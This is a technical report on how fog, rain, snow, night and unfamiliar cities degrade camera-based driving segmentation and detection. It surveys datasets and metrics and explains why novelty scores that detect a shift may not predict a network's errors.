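# Detecting adverse weather, night and unfamiliar places in driving perception

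## Driving perception, its training images and its test conditions

Driving perception is the part of an automated vehicle or driver-assistance system that turns sensor readings into a description of the road, including where the lane runs, which shapes are cars or pedestrians, and what a traffic light shows. Camera-based systems do this with neural networks trained on hand-labelled road images. Most of those images show streets in a few places on clear days. The networks make more mistakes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, and in unfamiliar cities, and no labels are available during driving to reveal those mistakes.

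Researchers have proposed two kinds of score that could give warning without labels. A novelty score measures how far an image lies from a reference set, usually the training images. It uses the image's features, the lists of numbers that a network computes from the pixels before producing its answer. An uncertainty score measures how uncertain the perception model's own outputs are. It is unclear whether either score rises when perception gets worse, or only when the image looks different.

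### Segmentation and detection

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, sidewalk, car or sky, to every pixel. For each pixel, the network computes one number per class, and the softmax function rescales these numbers so that they add up to one. The class with the largest number becomes the pixel's label, and that number is the confidence. The resulting map doesn't separate objects of the same class, so two parked cars that overlap in the image form a single patch of "car".

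Object detection produces a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (Hnewa and Radha, 2020) describes the two common designs. Faster R-CNN has two stages. It first proposes regions that may hold an object and discards near-duplicates, then assigns class probabilities to the remaining regions and adjusts their edges. YOLO works in one pass, dividing the image into grid cells and predicting boxes in each cell for the objects whose centres fall inside it. Such detectors generate many more candidate boxes than there are objects, and the system reports only those above a confidence threshold.

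A detector's best confidence threshold depends on the images. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a small YOLO person detector on clean and artificially degraded photographs. The threshold that best balanced missed people against false alarms was about 0.27 on clean images and about 0.05 on pixelated ones. A missed pedestrian can also leave no confidence value from which to compute uncertainty, because the detector may output no box there. A segmentation network, by contrast, outputs a prediction for every pixel.

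### What a network takes from its training images

Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers agree with the human labels on the training set. This procedure does not separate the features that define a class from those that merely accompany it in the training images. For example, *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) found that a model trained on images from German cities could not recognise traffic signs on American streets and mislabelled even the sky.

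Smaller differences in weather also affect accuracy. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues trained a segmentation network only on fair-weather images, then split the test images by outside temperature as a stand-in for cloud cover. Accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher on the cold, mostly cloudy images than on the whole test set, and 0.9 points lower on the warm, sunny ones. They attributed this to the softer light under cloud. Training for one of the two conditions improved results on that condition but did not help on the balanced set.

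Scene layout is another regularity. As a control, Cordts and colleagues ignored the test image and predicted, at each pixel position, the class most frequent there in the training set. This scored roughly 10% on mIoU, the standard segmentation measure. They took this low score as a sign of how varied the images are, but the control reached it using pixel position alone.

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

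A covariate shift changes how the input looks but not the set of classes. For example, thick fog on a Swiss street reduces contrast, but the road and cars still belong to the same classes. A semantic shift introduces objects whose class was absent from training. An auto-rickshaw is an example for a network trained on European streets, because none of the network's labels is correct for it.

This difference affects how useful a warning is. When an object of a new class appears, such as a rickshaw, the network is certain to make some error, so a score that flags the object also flags a mistake. In fog, every pixel still belongs to a class the network was trained on, and the network may well label it correctly. A warning can therefore correctly detect fog when the network has made no mistake. From here on, this report covers covariate shift, and includes semantic shift only where a dataset mixes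 the two.

### The datasets

Cityscapes is the usual starting point. Cordts and colleagues drove through 50 cities, mainly in Germany with some in neighbouring countries, in spring, summer and autumn. They labelled 5,000 images finely, which took more than an hour and a half each, and another 20,000 coarsely. The benchmark uses 19 classes. They left out heavy rain and snow because they thought such conditions need their own datasets and techniques. This makes Cityscapes a convenient reference set, since almost any adverse condition is new to a model trained on it.

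Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog to the same photographs. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, made 20,550 such images, 550 of them a carefully refined set that keeps the fine Cityscapes labels. They computed each foggy pixel I from the clear pixel R as

I = R · t + L · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βℓ),

where L is the colour of the light that the fog scatters, ℓ is the distance from the camera to the scene in metres, and β sets the thickness of the fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which works out at 2.996/β. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors under noise, lists the three levels as β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, or visibility of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. At the thickest level a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its original signal, and fog colour makes up the rest.

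Simulating fog keeps the street, camera and traffic identical so that only the fog changes, but the result is less realistic. The formula assumes uniform fog and daytime light, and the distances come from stereo depth estimates with holes that had to be filled. Hnewa and Radha decided against simulating rain because, in their experience, most well-known methods do not produce rain that looks real from a moving vehicle.

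ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021), contains 4,006 labelled images recorded in Switzerland in real adverse conditions: 1,000 in fog, 1,006 at night, 1,000 in rain and 1,000 in snow. It uses the 19 Cityscapes classes. The team kept only footage in which a single condition was present and intense, so the fog images come from dry days. Each adverse image is paired with a photograph of the same scene in clear daytime weather, which the team obtained by driving the route again and matching the GPS tracks. These pairs make it possible to vary the weather while holding the place approximately constant. However, the camera was outside the windshield at night and in normal conditions but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the images in those three sets differ from their clear partners in being taken through glass as well as in weather.

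The ACDC labels took 3.3 hours per image on average, in two passes. Annotators first labelled what they could make out in the adverse image alone and left doubtful pixels blank. They then used the clear photograph and the original video to fill in the blanks and correct mistakes. Accuracy on ACDC is therefore measured partly on regions that annotators could not label confidently from the adverse image alone. A separate mask marks these regions.

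BDD100K is far larger and much less controlled. Yu and colleagues gathered 100,000 forty-second videos from New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other parts of the United States, uploaded by tens of thousands of drivers. They annotated the frame at the tenth second of each video with boxes for ten object classes. A subset of 10,000 images has segmentation labels. Every annotated frame also has a weather label (clear, partly cloudy, overcast, rainy, snowy, foggy or undefined) and a time of day (daytime, dawn or dusk, night or undefined). The weather labels don't grade severity, so drizzle and downpour are both "rainy".

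These labels are the natural way to test whether a score can tell rain from clear weather, but some of them are wrong. In *Focusing on Discrimination Between Road Conditions and Weather in Driving Video Analysis*, Zhang, Kawasaki and colleagues (2021) show an image with a clear sky over a wet road that BDD100K labels "rainy". They note that the dataset's paper gives no criteria for the weather labels and suspect that annotators judged by eye. Hnewa and Radha also found several "rainy" images that show clear or cloudy weather, and they picked their rainy test set by hand. Neither paper estimates the share of wrong labels. Such errors mix the two groups, which will usually make any score look worse at separating them than it is.

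Weather station readings are not always reliable labels for driving images. Zhang and colleagues attached readings from 19 observatories to dash-camera images from western Japan and trained a classifier on them. It agreed with the station labels on 99% of test images, a figure inflated by near-identical frames in the training and test sets. It agreed with only 54% of the labels that the team assigned to the same test images by hand, based on the state of the road. Some station readings were clearly wrong for the car's location.

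Fog is scarce in BDD100K. Zhang and colleagues counted 48 foggy images among 29,699 daytime training images. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) reports only 13 foggy images in the whole validation set, so it leaves out fog and compares clear, rainy and snowy sets of 725 images each. In the segmentation subset, Sakaridis and colleagues counted 23 foggy, 213 rainy, 345 night and 765 snowy images. *A-BDD* (2024), which adds synthetic weather to BDD100K, puts the subset's original images at fewer than 20 foggy and fewer than 100 rainy. By either count, the subset has too few foggy images to be a good test of fog.

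Part of a model's measured segmentation error on adverse images comes from the labels. The annotators labelled these images exactly as they did normal ones, which according to Sakaridis and colleagues makes the ground truth unreliable. *Improving Predictive Performance and Calibration by Weight Fusion in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) describes an apparent systematic fault in the labelling tool, which gave the wrong class to correctly outlined objects.

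The Indian Driving Dataset (IDD) offers a change of place, with 10,004 labelled images from 182 drives in and around Bangalore and Hyderabad (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018). Road edges are often mud, motorcycles carry several riders, and dust, smog and light vary. A model that reached 70% mIoU on Cityscapes often labelled the flat ground beside an Indian road as road. IDD also has classes that Cityscapes lacks, including auto-rickshaws, animals and billboards, so it combines covariate and semantic shift. Measuring accuracy only on shared classes, as Varma and colleagues did with 16 labels common to four datasets, removes the new classes from the accuracy figure, but those objects still appear in the images and may affect a novelty score for the whole image.

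| Dataset | Place | Conditions | Training / validation / test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (fine labels) | Germany and neighbours | Fair weather, daytime | 2,975 / 500 / 1,525 |
| ACDC | Switzerland | Fog, night, rain, snow | 1,600 / 406 / 2,000 |
| BDD100K, detection | United States | Mixed, day and night | 70,000 / 10,000 / 20,000 |
| BDD100K, segmentation | United States | Mixed, mostly daytime | 7,000 / 1,000 / 2,000 |
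| IDD | India | Mixed light, dust and smog | about 70% / 10% / 20% of 10,004 |

### Measures of accuracy

Intersection over union (IoU) compares the pixels that a model assigns to a class with the pixels that truly belong to it. It equals TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correctly labelled pixels, FP the false positives and FN the misses. The mean over classes is mIoU. Suppose an image of 100 pixels has 70 of road, 20 of car and 10 of pedestrian, and the model labels all the road correctly but labels 2 car pixels and 6 pedestrian pixels as road.

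| Class | TP | FP | FN | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 70 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Car | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0.90 |
| Pedestrian | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.40 |

The mIoU is 0.73, although 92 of the 100 pixels are correct. The metric gives small classes the same weight as large ones, which suits driving. The Cityscapes benchmark adds up the pixel counts over the whole test set before dividing, so the published mIoU doesn't measure how badly the model did on any single image.

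For detection, a predicted box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold traces a curve of precision against recall. The area under this curve, after smoothing, is the average precision for a class, and the mean over classes is mAP. Yu and colleagues use the stricter COCO convention, which averages over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and gives lower numbers, so their figures are not directly comparable with mAP at 0.5. Average precision also tends to fall as the test set grows, which is why *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* used sets of equal size.

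### Measures of separation

AUROC measures how well a novelty score separates shifted images from reference images. It is the probability that a randomly drawn shifted image scores higher than a randomly drawn reference image, with ties counting half. For example, suppose three reference images score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three foggy images score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The foggy image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level. The calculation does not involve a perception model.

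FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate, and lower is better. Papers differ in which images they treat as positive. If shifted images are positive, FPR95 is a false alarm rate, the share of normal images flagged as shifted when 95% of shifted images are detected. If normal images are positive, it is a miss rate, the share of shifted images accepted as normal when 95% of normal images are accepted.

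The two versions of FPR95 can differ widely on the same scores. For example, a detector might score 100 normal images and 100 rainy ones. Ninety of the rainy images score above every normal image, and the other ten, taken in light drizzle, all score exactly in the middle of the normal range. With normal images as the positives, a threshold that accepts 95 of them also accepts the ten drizzle images, so FPR95 is 10%. With rainy images as the positives, the threshold has to drop to the middle of the normal range to catch 95 of them. That also flags half of the normal images, so FPR95 is 50%. The AUROC is 0.95 either way.

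## How far fog, rain, snow, night and new cities raise perception error

Networks trained on clear daytime images usually lose accuracy in adverse conditions, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the network. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tested five segmentation networks on the ACDC test set, which shows Swiss streets in adverse conditions. The networks had been trained only on Cityscapes, which shows German streets in clear weather. HRNet fell from 80.4% mIoU on Cityscapes to 35.3% on ACDC. DeepLabv2, an older design, fell from 65.1% to 38.0%, and so outscored HRNet on ACDC. All five networks scored lowest at night and highest in rain.

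These drops are measured across two datasets, because Sakaridis and colleagues did not label the clear counterparts of ACDC's adverse images. They argue that Switzerland, where ACDC was filmed, is close enough to the Cityscapes region to rule out geography as a cause. But ACDC was filmed with a GoPro, often through the windshield, so the camera and the glass account for some unknown part of each drop.

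### Fog

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight toward the camera. The added daylight is the same for two surfaces at the same distance, so in the fog formula given earlier, the difference in brightness between them is multiplied by t = e^(−βℓ), where β is the thickness of the fog and ℓ is the distance. The table shows this for two surfaces that, in clear air, differ by 80 levels on a camera's scale of 0 to 255.

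| β | Visibility | t at 50 m | The 80-level difference at 50 m | t at 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | about 600 m | 0.78 | 62 levels | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | about 300 m | 0.61 | 49 levels | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | about 150 m | 0.37 | 29 levels | 0.14 |

Fog removes the most contrast from distant objects, which also cover the fewest pixels. The class scores on ACDC are consistent with this. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of DeepLabv3+ on each condition and tested it on that condition. The fog copy reached an IoU of 53.5% on people and 40.1% on bicycles, while the snow copy reached 78.2% and 69.4%. The fog copy still reached 93.8% on road, a large surface that begins right in front of the car. A DeepLabv3+ trained only on Cityscapes reached 82.3% on road in fog but only 9.6% on people.

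### Night

Night images are darker than day images and have more noise relative to the signal, because little light reaches the sensor. Headlights and street lamps create glare and bright pools, and the areas between the pools can be almost black.

*LiDSeg* (2026), which proposes a method for making small segmentation networks resistant to weather, measured how uniform these changes are across channels, the parallel layers of an image or feature map. The difference between clear and degraded images correlated across channels at above 0.8 for fog, rain and snow, but at about 0.5 for night. The method adjusts each channel as a whole, which suits fog better than the scattered lamps in night scenes, and it was weakest at night.

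Sky shows the clearest drop at night. RefineNet, another of the networks trained on Cityscapes, which has only daytime skies, scored 93.9% on sky in ACDC's fog and 0.1% at night. The DeepLabv3+ copy trained on night images reached 84.2%, so night images mostly contain the information needed to recognise the sky. Buildings, vegetation and traffic signs also scored lowest at night among the four copies, but the person class scored higher at night (67.4%) than in fog (53.5%).

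Some of the remaining error arises because a network that sees only the adverse image lacks information it needs. Annotators could not identify some pixels in ACDC's adverse images without the clear photograph or the video, and for most classes these made up more than 5% of the pixels.

*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) trained the small detector YOLOv5s on different mixtures of 40,000 day and night images from BDD100K and tested it only on night images.

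| Day / night training images | mAP at 0.5 on night images |
|---|---|
| 40,000 / 0 | 31.8% |
| 35,000 / 5,000 | 41.9% |
| 30,000 / 10,000 | 43.4% |
| 25,000 / 15,000 | 44.1% |
| 20,000 / 20,000 | 45.5% |

Leaving out night images lowered the score by 13.7 points compared with the even mixture, and replacing an eighth of the day images with night images recovered 10.1 of those points. These figures measure the effect of training without night images, not the drop from day to night, which would need a daytime test of the same detector. Xu trained each model for only 20 epochs with a single random seed, so the small differences lower in the table may be noise.

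### Rain

Rain darkens pavement and makes it reflect lamps, vehicles and the sky. Drops on the lens or windshield blur and distort patches of the image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose *ICM* method adapts networks to bad weather, note that a wet sidewalk is easily confused with road.

All five Cityscapes-trained networks tested on ACDC in 2021 scored higher in rain than in its other adverse conditions, at 41.5% to 52.6% mIoU. Of the four DeepLabv3+ copies, the one trained on rain also scored highest, at 73.5%. ACDC's rain images were all recorded in daytime, because the team recorded only one adverse condition at a time. The figures therefore exclude rain after dark, when headlight reflections are strongest.

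### Snow

Snow covers the road edge, kerb and lane markings, hiding the cues that separate one surface from another. Among the four DeepLabv3+ copies, road and sidewalk both scored lowest in snow, at 91.9% and 70.9% IoU. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to the two surfaces looking alike under snow. A model can score above 90% on road and still make serious mistakes at the kerb, because road covers so many pixels that a misplaced edge barely changes its IoU.

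Accuracy drops more on grass and soil, which Cityscapes calls terrain. The Cityscapes-trained DeepLabv2 scored 39.0% on terrain in fog, 25.2% in rain and 3.6% in snow. Newer networks still make related errors. Li and colleagues found that a 2026 baseline built on DINOv3, a large network pretrained on web images, mixed up sky and road in snow and in fog.

### Unfamiliar cities

A new city can bring different junctions, road edges, vehicles and signs even in perfect weather. The failures described earlier, of German-trained networks on American signs and European-trained ones on Indian roadsides, are examples.

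*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares networks trained on Cityscapes and tested on other datasets without further training. RobustNet, a convolutional design from 2021, scored 50.7% mIoU on BDD100K and 58.6% on Mapillary Vistas, a large set of street photographs taken with many kinds of camera. The paper's own model, SIFR, scored 67.6% and 78.5%.

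Neither test isolates the effect of place. BDD100K also uses different cameras, includes some night and bad weather, and has the labelling errors described earlier, any of which could explain its lower scores. Mapillary's cameras and conditions vary too. Measuring how much a new city raises error would require the same camera, light and weather in both places, and equally careful labels.

### The same weather and different networks

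The next table gives mIoU on ACDC for five networks that learned segmentation only from Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues measured the first two, and the other three results come from the comparison that includes SIFR. CMFormer and HGFormer are transformer networks, which directly relate distant parts of an image.

| Network | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2 | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
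| HRNet | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| RobustNet | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| CMFormer | 77.8 | 33.7 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| HGFormer | 69.9 | 52.7 | 72.0 | 68.6 |

Night is hardest for every network, but the order of the other conditions varies. Fog is harder than rain for HRNet but easier than rain for CMFormer. The networks' ranking also varies by condition. CMFormer beats HGFormer by 7.9 points in fog but trails it by 19 points at night.

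SIFR shows how much scores have improved since 2021. It combines CLIP, which learned from images and captions, with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Both are foundation models, large networks pretrained on very broad image collections, and both stay fixed while the remaining layers learn segmentation from Cityscapes. SIFR reached 83.7% in fog, 75.3% in snow and 57.9% at night, ahead of earlier methods in those three conditions but not in rain. Its fog score is similar to the best clear-weather scores on Cityscapes, such as the 83.5% that *LiDSeg* lists for the network Mask2Former. The test images differ, so fog may still reduce SIFR's accuracy, but the 2021 fog scores are not a reliable guide to how fog affects current networks.

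The pretrained parts were probably trained on some web images of fog and darkness, even though SIFR's labelled training set contains none. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, also credits foundation models with much of the recent progress on unseen datasets. However, large pretrained networks do not always perform better. *U-SEG* (2026) reports that its DINOv2 models scored below an ordinary ResNet50 network on Cityscapes itself, despite repeated attempts to improve them, and attributes this to the lack of variety in the Cityscapes training images.

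Foggy Cityscapes gives a more controlled comparison, because it tests every network on the same streets with the same fog. *LiDSeg* reports mIoU on clear images and at the three fog levels.

| Network | Clear | β = 0.005 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.02 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet-23s | 77.8 | 66.1 | 62.2 | 56.1 | 21.7 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1 | 60.9 | 58.8 | 54.2 | 14.9 |
| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 76.2 | 74.5 | 70.8 | 12.7 |
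| BiSeNetV2 with LiDSeg | 76.7 | 76.3 | 75.7 | 74.2 | 2.5 |

For the first three networks, more than half of the loss appears at the lightest fog level, where a car 50 metres away keeps 78% of its signal. LiDSeg loses 0.4 points at that level.

LiDSeg adds a small side network that learns from pairs of clear photographs and their foggy versions. During pretraining, the side network helps to reconstruct the clear image from the foggy one, and its features feed into the segmentation network. LiDSeg then discards the part that produces the reconstruction. Extra size does not explain the gain, because a BiSeNetV2 widened to the same size and trained on the same foggy images without the side network still lost 13.5 points. Keeping the side network but dropping the reconstruction task lowered the average score in fog from 75.4% to 66.7%.

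The paper also reports how far each network's features moved between clear and foggy versions of the same scene. The average distance was 0.343 for plain BiSeNetV2 and 0.186 with LiDSeg. With LiDSeg, fog still moved the features more than half as far, but the loss of accuracy was only about a sixth as large. The ratio of distances is rough because the two networks' features have no common scale. Still, the example shows that the loss of accuracy depends on the network as well as the fog, so the same foggy image can be almost harmless for one network and cause serious errors in another.

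### Training on adverse images

Training on labelled images of adverse conditions removes much of the loss. HRNet's score on ACDC rose from 35.3% to 75.0% after it was trained on the dataset's 1,600 labelled images. When trained on both ACDC and Cityscapes, it scored 74.8% on ACDC and 81.2% on the good-weather images of Cityscapes, slightly above the 80.4% it scored when trained on Cityscapes alone.

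Sakaridis and colleagues also tested each DeepLabv3+ copy on the conditions that it had not seen.

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

Training on any one condition raised the scores on all the others. Even training on night images raised the score in daytime fog, from 45.7% to 58.5%. Part of this gain probably comes from the camera and country, which are the same in every ACDC set, rather than from weather. Night scores also rose but stayed the lowest, and the model copies trained on daytime conditions reached only 38.0% to 46.0% at night.

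Night also remains the hardest condition for networks trained on all four conditions. The largest LiDSeg model, fine-tuned on ACDC's labels, scored 64.6% at night on the test set and between 74.0% and 78.6% in the other conditions. Night scores also vary with the sample. The paper's models scored 54.9% to 56.0% on the 106 night images of the validation set, about nine points below the result on the 500 test images. Differences of a few points between conditions or methods therefore deserve little weight when they come from the validation set alone.

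Labels are expensive, so much research tries to adapt a Cityscapes network with unlabelled adverse images. A common approach has the network label the new images, then trains it mainly on the labels it is confident about. In 2021, Sakaridis and colleagues tried eight adaptation methods on ACDC, and six scored below the unadapted network's 38.0%. The best reached 45.7%, less than the 47.1% that the same architecture achieved with only 100 labelled ACDC images.

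By 2026, Li and colleagues had reached 75.7% on the ACDC test set without using ACDC labels, above HRNet's fully supervised 75.0% from 2021 and below the 78.4% that *LiDSeg* lists for the best supervised model. For surfaces such as road, sidewalk and sky, their method copies patches that the network labels confidently over uncertain patches of the same class in the same image, then trains the network to keep its answer unchanged. This added 1.3 to 2.0 points to the DINOv3 baseline. An earlier method with an older pretrained network had reached 70.4%, so the newer network accounts for more of the improvement than the patches do. The gains were mainly in fog and snow, and Li and colleagues suspect that the method helps less on very dark nights, where sky and vegetation are hard to tell apart.

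### Real and artificial weather

Scores on artificial fog are a poor guide to scores on real fog. LiDSeg's two models trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored about 74% on that dataset's thickest artificial fog, but between 50.4% and 53.5% on two small sets of real foggy photographs, Foggy Zurich (40 labelled images) and Foggy Driving (101). The real photographs also show different streets and come from different cameras, so unrealistic fog is only one possible reason for the gap of more than 20 points.

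The ACDC results suggest that artificial fog in training does not always help. In the 2021 tests, an older model trained on Foggy Cityscapes scored 45.6% in ACDC's real fog, while RefineNet, trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored 46.4%. Another model, which also learned from unlabelled real fog in Zurich, scored 51.2%.

Xu used CycleGAN, a generative network that turns day photographs into night-style ones, to add artificial night images to the training data. This raised the mAP of a detector trained without real night images from 31.8% to 37.9%, but replacing 5,000 day images with real night images gave 41.9%. With an even mixture of real day and night images, the generated ones added only 0.2 points. Some generated images had visible faults, such as green noise in the sky.

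## Detecting a shift and predicting an error are different tests

How unfamiliar an image looks does not determine how badly a network handles it. A score that flags every foggy image would be a useful warning for HRNet, which did badly on ACDC's foggy images, but would mostly raise false alarms for SIFR, which did well on them.

Researchers can test a warning score in two ways. Shift detection measures how well the score separates foggy images from clear ones. Many researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, a term that also covers detecting images of new classes. Error prediction measures how well the score, computed without labels, predicts where or how badly the network is wrong.

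### Four cases

A network can handle an image well or badly, whether or not the image is familiar. The examples below assume a network trained on clear daytime streets and an alarm that responds only to unfamiliar images.

| Case | Example | What the alarm does |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar and harmful | At night, the network labels the black sky as building | Fires, and perception is worse |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | In fog, the network still labels the road, cars and people correctly | Fires, and nothing is wrong |
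| Familiar and harmful | At noon, a child stands half hidden between parked cars, and the network labels the child as car | Stays silent during a dangerous mistake |
| Familiar and harmless | At noon, the same street is empty and the network labels it correctly | Stays silent, and nothing is wrong |

*Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020) gives a simple example of an unfamiliar but harmless input. Each training example consists of two numbers, both usually between −3 and 3. The label depends only on the sign of the first number, apart from a little noise. The input (1, 1000) is far from the training data, but the rule that fits the data still gives the right label. A colour cast from a new camera could be just as harmless to a network that recognises cars by their shape.

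A network can make errors on familiar images because it may not have learned its training set perfectly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), an image classifier mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives a driving example in which a model fails to learn a traffic sign because the developers tuned its training for the best overall score.

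Replacing the network can also make a harmful image harmless without changing its novelty, if the reference set and the features used to measure novelty stay the same.

### A perfect AUROC with no information about error

Suppose a novelty score gives the following results on 300 images. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Images | Novelty scores | Share of pixels labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
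| Normal | 100 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 10% |
| Light rain | 100 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 10% |
| Night | 100 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 40% |

Every rain image scores higher than every normal image, so the AUROC for rain is 1.0. It is also 1.0 for night. Night quadruples this network's error, while rain does not increase it. The AUROC doesn't use the errors in the last column, so it would still be 1.0 for night if the network made no mistakes there.

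An alarm set at 0.5 would flag all 200 rain and night images. Among these images, a high score is as likely to come from harmless rain as from a dangerous night. Their average error is 25%, against 10% for the rest, but that gap depends on the mix of rain and night. With 190 rain images and 10 night images, the flagged images would have an average error of 11.5%, even with the same score and network.

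The correlation between average novelty and average error across the three conditions is 0.5, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. It arises only because the normal images are both the most familiar and among the easiest, so it is weaker evidence that novelty follows error than it may appear.

### Three levels at which a score can follow error

A score can correlate with error across conditions, across images within one condition, or across pixels or objects within one image, and each level supports a different decision.

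- **Across conditions.** The average score is higher in conditions where the average error is higher. An engineer could use this to decide where to collect more training images or which conditions to exclude from the operational design domain.
- **Across images.** Among images taken in the same condition, such as 500 night images, those with higher scores have more errors. A vehicle could use this to trust one frame less than another while it drives through the same darkness.
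- **Within an image.** Wrongly labelled pixels or objects score higher than correctly labelled ones. A planner could then distrust the left kerb and still rely on the road ahead.

A novelty score can track error across conditions without tracking it within each condition. Computing one correlation over images pooled from several conditions can hide this. Suppose four day images have novelty scores of 1 or 3 and errors of 5% or 15%, with one image for each combination. Four night images have novelty scores of 7 or 9 and errors of 35% or 45%, again with one image for each combination. Within the day images, the correlation between novelty and error is zero, because images with a novelty of 1 have the same errors as images with a novelty of 3. It is also zero within the night images, but over all eight images it is 0.90.

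The pooled figure is correct, but it measures only the difference between day and night, which a clock could detect nearly as well. In a vehicle already driving at night, this score would not help identify which frames to distrust.

*Defensive Perception* (Vogt, Buehler and Schutera, 2023) proposes using one uncertainty score both to detect that a vehicle has left its operational design domain and to estimate the network's performance. On handwritten digits rotated in steps of five degrees, the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between uncertainty and error. Both rise with the angle, so the correlation is evidence that the score tracks error across angles, but it doesn't show whether the score picks out the misread digits among those rotated by the same angle.

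A score can also rank pixels correctly within each image without showing which image has more errors. Suppose a network mislabels 10 of 100 pixels in one image, and the score is 0.9 on those pixels and 0.1 on the others. In another image it mislabels 40 of 100 pixels, and the score is 0.45 on those and 0 on the others. Within each image, the score ranks every wrong pixel above every correct one. But the average score is 0.18 in both images, so a warning based on that average would not reflect the fourfold difference in error.

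### The risk-coverage curve

Measuring error prediction starts with ranking the images from least to most uncertain, or from least to most novel. The system then accepts the best-ranked images and rejects the others. Coverage is the share of images it accepts. Selective risk is the average error on the accepted images:

selective risk = (sum of the errors on accepted images) / (number of accepted images).

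Repeating this for every possible cut-off gives the risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out how n images give n points, with the point for i accepted images at coverage i/n. Risk falls as coverage shrinks if the score tracks error. If the score is unrelated to error, the expected curve is flat, because rejecting images at random doesn't change the expected average error of the rest.

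Many papers count each prediction as right or wrong. That suits a classifier that gives one answer per image, but a segmentation model almost always mislabels some pixels in a street image. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, note that plain accuracy is often a poor measure for pixel-level tasks, and their definition of risk allows other error measures. For driving images, the error could be the share of wrong pixels, or one minus the mean IoU of the classes in the image, which gives small classes more weight.

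### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio compares a score with the best possible ranking. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, define it by assuming that an oracle supplies the correct answer for each rejected prediction. Rejected predictions then count as zero error, and the average runs over all predictions, including rejected ones. Traub and colleagues call this average the generalised risk. Random rejection lowers it in a straight line, on average, from the original error to zero. Rejecting the worst predictions first gives the steepest fall. The ratio is

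PRR = (area between the random curve and the score's curve) / (area between the random curve and the best possible curve).

A PRR of 1 means the score ranks errors as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative value means the score tends to be higher on good predictions than on bad ones.

Suppose five night images, A to E, have errors of 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. An uncertainty score ranks them, from most to least uncertain, as B, A, D, C, E.

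| Rejected so far | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalised risk, by score | Generalised risk, at random | Generalised risk, best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% | 16% | 12% |
| B, A | 60% | 13.3% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| B, A, D | 40% | 15% | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| B, A, D, C | 20% | 10% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| All | 0% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0% |

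The selective risk rises from 13.3% to 15% when the system rejects D, because D was one of the best images. In the four middle rows, the score's curve lies 0, 4, 2 and 2 points below the random curve, a total of 8. The best possible curve lies 4, 4, 4 and 2 points below the random curve, a total of 14. The PRR is the ratio of the areas between these curves and the random curve. Because the rows are equally spaced, this equals the ratio of the totals, 8/14, or 0.57.

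When each prediction is either right or wrong, the PRR equals 2 × AUROC − 1, where the AUROC is the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a right one. Papers on error prediction often report this AUROC. The AUROC for shift detection is calculated the same way, but its positive cases are shifted images instead of mistakes, so the same uncertainty score can have very different AUROCs on the two tests.

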